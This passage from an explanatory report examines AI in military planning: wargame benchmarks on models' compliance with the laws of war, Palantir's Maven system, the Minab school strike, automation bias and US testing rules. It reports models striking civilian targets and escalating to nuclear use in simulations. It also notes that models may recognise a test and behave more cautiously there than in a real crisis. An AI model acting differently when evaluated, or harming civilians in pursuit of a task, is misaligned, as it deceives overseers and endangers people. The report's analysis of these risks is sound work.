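Two benchmarks test whether models keep to the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' program to an air conflict among six nations over 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ten in each of three regions. Newer models have since replaced all three. He counted strikes on purely civilian targets, which break the rule that attackers may aim only at military objectives (the principle of distinction). He also counted strikes on dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, which can be lawful.

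| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The region made little difference to the civilian strikes. To estimate harm, Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three historical attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would not have shown most of the increase.

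The list of actions probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because 15 of the 30 were strikes. Five of those were on civilian targets, including a refugee camp. Six nations choosing three actions a turn at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets per game, so even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided them. A commander would still be answerable for a single strike on a hospital. Drinkall did not simulate missing or uncertain information.

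*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models proposed a course of action in each scenario. AI judges scored every plan from 0 to 1 for its military quality and checked it against lists of legal requirements drawn up by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 percent of the instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. Their makers have all since announced newer flagship models. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied between 31 and 38.5 percent of the time, and compressing them to run faster made them worse. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fell from 31 to 7.5 percent.

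The researchers then deleted some sentences from each scenario or replaced facts with conflicting reports. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, had the following results.

| Reports given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Quality of its plans |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

Contradictions in the reports hurt the models' performance far more than gaps of the same size. According to Li and colleagues, models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. When much of the information was missing, they relied on whatever numbers remained, such as troop counts, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for more information. Against such models, an enemy who can plant false reports gains more than one who can only jam true ones. Some of the loss in performance is unavoidable, because nobody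 can choose a target that the report no longer mentions. The study has no scores for human officers given the same damaged reports, which would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the law 3.8 percentage points more often on average. How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, yet Claude complied more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, even though Li and colleagues considered the violence comparable.

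WARBENCH's results warrant some caution. Three of the models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as the judges. When given the experts' lists, AI judges agreed with human experts on about 89 percent of a sample of 27 cases, which is good, but the error rate is still larger than some of the gaps between models. WARBENCH also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until 5 March.

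### From the game to a real crisis

One reason not to read these results as forecasts is that they change easily with the game's setup. Adding a deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior, and a different list of actions might have done the same to Drinkall's results. The roles assigned to the models also matter. Payne credits Gemini with a strategy of deliberate unpredictability, but his briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Claude wrote in much the same way when it played that leader. Rivera and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such games.

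The referee is another source of variation. A language model wrote each day's consequences in Rivera and colleagues' games, and language models graded WARBENCH. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how consistent such referees are on 378 moves from an exercise about an AI security incident. He kept the players' moves and the dice rolls fixed and asked the same AI referee to rule again. When the referee started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes changed. When it set the odds freely, 14 to 16 percent changed. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the total number of successes moved by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. An average over many games may therefore look stable even when individual rulings are not. Epstein has not shown that grading against a checklist, as in WARBENCH, is equally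 unstable.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. But the nations had names like Red, Orange and Purple, and their leaders chose actions from a fixed list, so a model trained on text about wargames could have identified the scenario as one. A model may escalate less in what it identifies as a safety test, and then be more dangerous in a real crisis than its score suggests. It may also treat the scenario as a game and use nuclear weapons as freely as people do in strategy games, but be more careful when the messages look real. Researchers could test for either effect by presenting the same crisis once as an obvious game and once in the format of real military reports.

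Human players also know that nothing is at stake, and armies still learn from them, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. When experts and models play the same game, the lack of real stakes can't by itself explain why the models are more aggressive. But people have habits formed in situations where their actions had consequences, and those habits may return in full in a real crisis. Nobody has a comparable basis for predicting what a model would do.

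The rankings don't look reliable either. Claude 2.0 was among the least escalatory models in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in a larger share of its games than either rival in 2026. Gemini 2.5 struck the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's games, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that clearly chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's. These results don't contradict each other, because both the model versions and the games differed, but they do mean that an army can't pick a supplier based on one benchmark and assume that the supplier's next model will behave the same way.

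Despite these limitations, the studies show that models of different generations, from several companies, tended to escalate and seldom backed down in games with different rules. Drinkall built on Rivera and colleagues' program, so those two studies aren't fully independent, but Payne built his own. One badly written prompt is a poor explanation for a tendency that keeps appearing when the models and the wording change. An army therefore has reason to look for the same behaviour in its own system, even though nobody can say how often it would occur in a real headquarters.

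### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A single nuclear strike in a simulation proves that the model can choose one. A clean record proves much less. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of launching a nuclear strike in any one crisis. Its chance of getting through $n$ independent crises without one is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes in its 30 games. A model that launched strikes in 9.5 percent of games would still have a 5 percent chance of playing 30 games without one, so this result can't rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 games without a strike.

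Even 3,000 test runs would cover only crises like the ones in the test. A year of open-ended games might not have shown how GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline. Similarly, the Go programs had weaknesses that did not show up in their long winning records.

A failure can also mislead if it depends on something that exists only in the game. For example, a headquarters is unlikely to give its software a menu that includes a strike on a refugee camp. Testers therefore have to work out whether whatever triggered each failure also exists in real command, as deadlines and contradictory reports plainly do. If it does, the army can change the system or keep it away from that decision. As with weaknesses found in a plan, a false alarm does little harm, but an army that trusts a misleading clean record may discover the system's failures during a war.

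### Two systems that have never met

Even if two armies each test their own system thoroughly, the systems could still behave badly together. In an invented example, North and South each have a system that monitors the other side and recommends an alert level. South moves some missile launchers for maintenance. North's system detects the movement, can't determine the reason, and recommends a slightly stronger response as a precaution. South's system detects North's preparations and does the same. Each response is defensible on the information available, but it gives the other side more reason for alarm.

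Suppose two armies each have a system that answers any move with one 1.2 times as strong. Each army tested its system against a simulated opponent whose replies were only 0.7 times as strong as the moves it received. In those tests, the alarm shrinks with every full exchange, because 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84. When the two real systems face each other, it grows, because 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. The results below start from an alarm of 10 points.

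| Full exchanges | In each army's tests | Between the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 29.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 61.9 |

Each army has test results showing that its system calms a crisis. But each assumed something wrong about the other, and neither can correct that error by testing because neither will give its enemy a copy of its system.

Faster exchanges make the error harder to catch. If each exchange takes a minute instead of a day, the two governments have five minutes instead of five days to telephone each other and explain the launchers, and the officers who are supposed to check each recommendation have seconds. An accident like those in Payne's games could start the same process, since only one side would know it was an accident.

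Real systems don't respond to each other in fixed proportions, and the published experiments only partly test how different systems interact. In each game run by Rivera and colleagues or by Drinkall, all the nations used the same model. Payne's games did pair different models, and the outcome depended heavily on the pairing. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40. When the two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and GPT-5.2 won all three with a deadline. After a nuclear-level action by one side, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Each model played itself only once, so these results don't give reliable rates, but they do show that testing a system against a copy of itself can miss what happens against a different system.

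Such systems would normally need a person's approval to use weapons. Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely to advise leaders than to act alone, but warn that leaders who come to rely on the advice may leave the model effectively in charge. An army could also set its system to respond less strongly to unexplained moves. If North lowered its factor from 1.2 to 0.8, the product with South's would be 0.96 and the alarm would slowly fade, even if South changed nothing. But North would also respond more weakly if the launchers were the start of a real attack.

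## AI decision support in operations and the ethical stakes

The US military already uses AI decision-support software in war, with people approving what it proposes. Its main system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Nothing public suggests that Maven learned tactics by fighting simulated battles, but its use is still relevant to one of the conditions for transfer, that a system must behave the same within a staff as it does alone.

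### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven now combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in a single display, and uses image recognition to find and sort possible targets, according to Vincent's *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). For a chosen target, it can also compare the available weapons and offer the commander options.

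A strike still involves many people. The process has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officers now use Maven between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews.

Officials have mostly praised Maven's speed. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes its use at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that one decision took three minutes and might have taken "two or three hours" five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered artillery to strike it. This is one officer's estimate for one decision. No second team worked on the same problem without Maven, and the time saved is not evidence that the target was the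 right one.

Officials have said less about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that AI tools were helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. The most detailed account on the record comes from Ryan Samuelson, the chief data officer of US Transportation Command, who told Vincent that his staff built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One app summarised a day's aircraft and cargo movements, including late ones, in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

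Nearly everything known about targeting, including the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, comes from unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources, as relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), said that Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Sources who spoke to CBS News in Morocco described a more modest role, in which Claude let officers query the data in plain English. The BBC's sources, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, said that Claude and other language models helped to identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for superiors. These accounts are compatible, but none shows how much any particular decision depended on Claude. The number of proposals that officers rejected isn't public.

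Maven has since stopped using Claude, so any record it built up in the first months of the war partly reflects a model it no longer contains. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In October a spokesperson said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had taken over (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*) and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has published nothing that would let outsiders check the claim about operational impact.

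### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public knows of them through a Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times, that relied on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry.

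These officials described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017 and a painted playground by 2018. One analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The order for an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets, then left less time to check them. With Maven, work on target lists took several minutes instead of the hours staff had needed in earlier conflicts.

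The officials also said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The company also said nothing showed its software was to blame. Sankar called Bloomberg's account of over-reliance inaccurate. He thought human error was likely but deferred to the final report.

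Staff cuts removed another possible check. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and one other. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

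None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. The database entry was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven, and staff working without Maven might have made the same mistake. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part.

If the officials are right, the disturbance was an ordinary one, an out-of-date record. The Army's simulated commanders never faced one, because a simulator has an accurate record of where everything is. The tools in the Air Force's DASH 3 sprint worked from data that people had already checked. A test of Maven alone might not have revealed the problem either, because the danger came from its use by people who misunderstood what it did. By Palantir's account, finding bad intelligence wasn't the software's job, so it could have passed a test of every task it was meant to do.

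Palantir has since added checks that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well the checks work also requires knowing how many anomalies they missed. The Pentagon could measure how many are caught and missed by planting 50 outdated records among genuine ones and counting how many the staff and software find together.

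### Why a war record is hard to read

Researchers can't draw much evidence from real operations so far, in part because the outcomes they need are secret. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven remains classified.

Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven reportedly arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version The Intercept published.

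| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because strikes more than doubled. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Even those 19 can't be attributed to Maven, because shortly before it arrived President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes there. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading of the figures, but they are not evidence that it increased harm either.

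A before-and-after comparison is weak because, outside a simulator, nobody can go back and try the other choice. Nobody learns what officers who struck a target proposed by Maven would have chosen without it, or what would have happened if they had struck a target they rejected.

People also correct the software's mistakes, so the results of strikes don't show how many it made. If it proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and officers strike everything except the errors they catch, the strikes will include only the errors they missed.

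| Errors officers catch | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Visible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 960 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 20 of 50 | 980 | 30 | 3.1% |
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

If $e$ is the share of proposals that are wrong and $c$ the share of those errors that officers catch, the visible rate is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}.$$

An army that saw only the 1 percent might conclude that it could safely cut the reviewers or double the pace. The visible rate could then rise to as much as 5 percent without any change in the software. Officers can also make the software look worse than it is by rejecting good proposals or adding bad targets of their own.

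### Records that would help

Most of these problems have partial remedies, and the easiest is to keep better records. For each proposal, an army would need to record the data as they stood at the time, the software version, the recommendation, how long each person spent on it, what they changed and why, and any disturbances, such as a lost satellite feed. Analysts could then separate the software's errors from the staff's and see whether either rose when the data got worse.

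The records should include what an officer would have done unaided. A shadow trial can capture this by hiding the software's recommendation until the staff has decided. Comparing the two decisions won't show how the rejected one would have turned out, but many errors concern facts that can be checked whether or not a strike takes place, such as whether a building is a school. An independent team could check 100 randomly chosen proposals, including rejected ones, against the original sources. If 5 percent of all proposals were wrong, the team would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one error.

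Maven's change of language models offers another comparison. If the Pentagon kept officers' questions to Claude and its answers, it could ask the new models the same questions and have people grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. That would test Sankar's claim on real wartime data.

Transport would be a good place to start testing AI decision support. If an app reports that six flights were late, staff can check the arrival log, and a wrong summary rarely kills anyone. The command could even give the app to randomly chosen teams, which it could hardly do for strikes on a city.

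Secrecy makes all this harder but not impossible, since cleared auditors could study the records and publish only the rates. The Pentagon already publishes some outcomes. In a report required by Congress, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that both the House and Senate versions of this year's defence bill would force the Pentagon to release the Minab findings, though the House version would require release only to a committee.

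Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who or what made the decision. He has seen false assumptions go unchallenged in many strikes that killed civilians. AI that copies the existing process can repeat such errors faster.

### How people change a system's robustness

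Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on machine advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured one form of it in 1999, in a simulated flight task with students. Some students had only gauges, while others also had a computer aid that warned them of events on the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Both groups could see the events on their gauges, but the students with the aid had come to wait for its warnings. The officials described similar behavior at Centcom, saying that staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but nobody has measured automation bias there.

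In 2024, Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would act on bad advice. Participants briefly saw aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images without its mark and had to identify it and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision more than half the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second.

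They were not trained officers, and deferring to an adviser is sensible if the adviser is usually right but can hurt if the advice is poor. Suppose a person classifies 70 percent of targets correctly, defers to the software in two-thirds of disagreements, and makes errors independently of the software's.

| Accuracy of the software | Accuracy of the person alone | Accuracy of the two together |
|---|---|---|
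| 90%, as in testing | 70% | 83% |
| 50%, as in difficult field conditions | 70% | 57% |

In testing, a person working with the software does better than one working alone, and deferring to it looks like good teamwork. If the software does worse in the field and the person keeps deferring to it, the two together do worse than the person would have done alone. Keeping a person in the loop therefore protects against software that works in testing but not in the field only if that person notices when it has become less reliable.

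Training may reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Over-reliance appeared mostly among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that gives its officers a short course on a new tool might leave them with just enough knowledge to be most prone to over-reliance.

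The Patriot air-defence system shows how such reliance can endanger friendly forces in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the mass missile attack it was designed for, when nobody could judge each missile in time. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

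The mix of friendly flights and missiles affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles, as in the war the Army fought, nearly one alarm in three would be false, and operators who fired at every alarm would often be wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, which is closer to the war the Army had prepared for, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. Britain's inquiry into the Tornado found that the software had used overly broad criteria and classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

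Distrusting the machine does not prevent mistakes, however. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed human error under stress. Better displays, or more trust in the correct ones, might have prevented the deaths.

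### Whose lives the score counts

The Army's simulated commanders trained on scores that gave civilians no weight, and civilians get none unless someone adds it. Suppose a score subtracts one point for each friendly soldier killed and $w$ points for each civilian. The first plan would cost four soldiers and no civilians, and the second would cost two soldiers and ten civilians. The second scores higher whenever

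$$-2 - 10w > -4,$$

which means whenever $w$ is below 0.2. Leaving civilians out sets $w$ to zero, even if nobody meant to make that choice.

Some people find it repugnant to put a number on a child's life, and the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. Programmers can respect that ban by excluding such plans before any scoring begins. But many lawful attacks endanger civilians nearby, and planning software that compares these attacks has to give that harm some weight. If the weight is stated, critics can challenge it. Programmers can instead leave this judgement to a commander, who then needs an unbiased estimate of the civilian harm from each plan.

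Robustness scores can also leave out harm to civilians. A learned commander could respond to late reports by shelling every village along the road before its tanks move in. Its own losses would barely rise, so a tester who counted only those would call it robust. The harm would fall on civilians instead, and an army that fielded the system because of its score would endanger people who had no say in the decision.

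Detection scores can mislead in a similar way, because software can succeed at finding a vehicle without establishing who is in it. In 2019, as US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

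Soldiers accept danger, and human commanders already have to risk a few of them at times to save many. But an officer who orders a diversion likely to cause heavy casualties can be asked why, and has to face the unit afterwards. In a learned commander, a programmer may have set the weights for that trade-off years earlier, without knowing the mission. Written weights are easier to inspect than a general's instincts, but this helps only if a commander with authority over the operation reads them and accepts them as his or her own.

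Accepting losses also requires a reliable estimate of them. In the earlier example, Alder lost four units in simulation and nine in the field. A general who approved Alder's plan because the objective justified losing four units might have refused to lose nine. The soldiers agreed to serve under someone who weighs their lives against the mission, and an inflated robustness score leads that person to underestimate how many lives are at risk.

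### Responsibility when approval takes seconds

In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but did not say directly whether that would always be true. An officer at African Lion told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer. The rules on attacks in the Pentagon's law of war manual likewise "impose obligations on persons", according to Banner & Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026).

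The pace can make this hard to live up to. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. Sankar has said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If each of the 50 worked 80 hours, the human work of planning a strike has fallen from about four hours to 14 seconds. Sankar was describing planning, not final approval, and he presents targeting as a process in which the machine doesn't make the choice. But someone who approves a strike planned in 14 seconds has much less human work to rely on than before.

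A short final approval can still be responsible if others have done careful work earlier. A surgeon doesn't repeat every blood test before operating. But mistakes can get through when each person assumes that somebody else has checked. In the accounts of Minab, the approving officers could say they relied on the database, its keepers that they never received the analyst's note, and the staff that they thought Maven had performed a check. Palantir could cite its contract. Blaming only the last person to approve the strike would excuse the leaders who set the pace and cut the reviewers, and who had more power to prevent such a mistake.

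These leaders could also have made time for independent review with relatively few people. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The one person left on Centcom's civilian-harm team would have needed 21 working days.

### The case for better information

Supporters of these systems have a serious argument, because many civilians die when forces know too little about what they are hitting. Palantir now stresses civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). At Minab, the playground was visible in commercial images eight years before the strike, and a program that compared new images with old database entries might have flagged the discrepancy. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. This suggests that militaries have the wrong priorities,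 which they could change.

Refusing the technology also has drawbacks. General Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but that it would be foolish not to adopt AI because adversaries will. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one dangerous exercise. A faster staff may also stop an attack that a slower one could not stop in time.

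Whether AI decision support makes civilians safer depends largely on what an army does with the time it saves. If better information halves the share of strikes that are wrong but the army strikes three times as often, wrong strikes rise by half. Feldstein thinks the main purpose of these systems at present is to produce as many valuable targets as possible. If so, better accuracy alone won't make civilians safer.

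When leaders overestimate a system's robustness, their confidence in it persuades them to speed up operations and cut checks. The attacking force gets most of the benefit from speed, while people living near the targets bear much of the risk if the software does worse than its tests suggested. Those people never agreed to that risk, so an army should demand much stronger evidence of robustness for a system that chooses targets than for one that lists late flights.

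## What US rules require before such a system is used

US policy requires more evidence for systems that attack targets than for software that lists late flights. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, a kind of test the simulated commanders never faced. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply if an army uses a learned commander without connecting it to a weapon.

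### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both need realistic operational testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they meet three requirements. They must work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for instructions. They must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their harm.

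The directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, jamming, decoys, poor communications and unanticipated situations. A realistic test would therefore include decoys such as the inflatable tank. Under the same definition, keeping failures rare does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A squad like Corbett's, which had no losses because it never fought, could not pass such a test on its casualty figures alone.

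The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons would perform as expected. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the current wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since a clean test record can't rule out a later failure. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than one battle in 20, testers need 59 consecutive battles without a failure. For fewer than one in 100, they need 299. A programme manager could defend either number, because the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

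The robustness requirement is also open to interpretation, because testers must confirm that the AI in a weapon is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements mention late reports but not false ones, a system that treats every false report as true can still meet them. The clause about adaptive adversaries should prevent this, but only if testers give the opposing force time to look for weaknesses, as the researchers who beat the Go programs did.

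Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must confirm that the tests covered possible enemy action, that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and that someone will watch for changes in the system's data and surroundings. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing requirements.

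According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover laboratory research. The Army's learned commanders were laboratory projects, so their developers did not have to meet the directive's standards.

The directive may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

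### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to operate them. A lawyer could argue that this includes targeting software in a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in practice people still read the directive as about drones and munitions.

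Very different rules could therefore apply to the same learned commander, depending on how an army uses it. The categories below are a plausible reading of the directive, not an official ruling.

| Use of the software | Likely category | Realistic testing under the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a plan that a staff turns into orders | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| Ranks targets inside a weapon system, and an operator picks one | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Yes | No |
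| Sends armed drones against targets it has chosen | Autonomous weapon system | Yes | Yes, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |

Maven falls between the top two rows, because it ranks targets for people but isn't part of any single weapon. Software that drafts plans could also do the most damage of the three, because a bad plan can send a whole brigade to the wrong side of a river, whereas a bad choice of target may destroy one building.

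CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. This would cover a program that commands a swarm of drones, but not one that only makes recommendations, even if staff under time pressure relied on them heavily. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the directive's definitions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that they need an update because there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

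The June memorandum narrows the gap by requiring tests of all AI that national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Its definition of robustness is close to NIST's but adds performance "outside intended operating conditions". Under that definition, a commander trained only on the TigerClaw river crossing would have to perform well in very different battles. However, the memorandum does not require field tests or tests against a thinking opponent. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review, and they can classify those methods where they see a need.

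### A simulator approved for one purpose

The Pentagon uses a separate process, called verification, validation and accreditation, to decide when to trust a simulation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks how closely it matches the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that use. When the StarCraft agent drove armour over impassable ground, it exposed a failure of verification, because the designers had meant the ground to stop it. A wrong estimate of a tank's firepower would be a failure of validation, because the program could apply the estimate as intended and still predict the wrong losses.

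Accreditation for one use doesn't carry over to another. If the Army accredited OpSim for training brigade staffs, the official in charge would ask whether it gives officers believable problems and runs fast enough for a class. Casualty figures 50 percent too high on both sides might be acceptable, because the officers would still practise making decisions and passing on orders. An instructor could stop the exercise if the officers exploited a fault in the simulated terrain.

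That approval would not show that OpSim can measure a learned commander's robustness. To accredit it for that use, the official might require OpSim to predict which of two commanders loses fewer units when a third of the reports arrive late. If their simulated losses are one unit apart, each figure must be within half a unit of the true loss to guarantee the right order. Nobody could show that OpSim is this accurate without comparing its results with field results, so accreditation would require the kind of paired test that robotics researchers already run.

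A learned commander also makes validation harder because its best tactics may depend on situations in which analysts haven't checked the simulator. Analysts would have to examine the trained agent's battles and validate the simulator again for the situations in which the agent wins. They would have to repeat this check each time they fixed a fault and retrained the agent.

### Who does the checking

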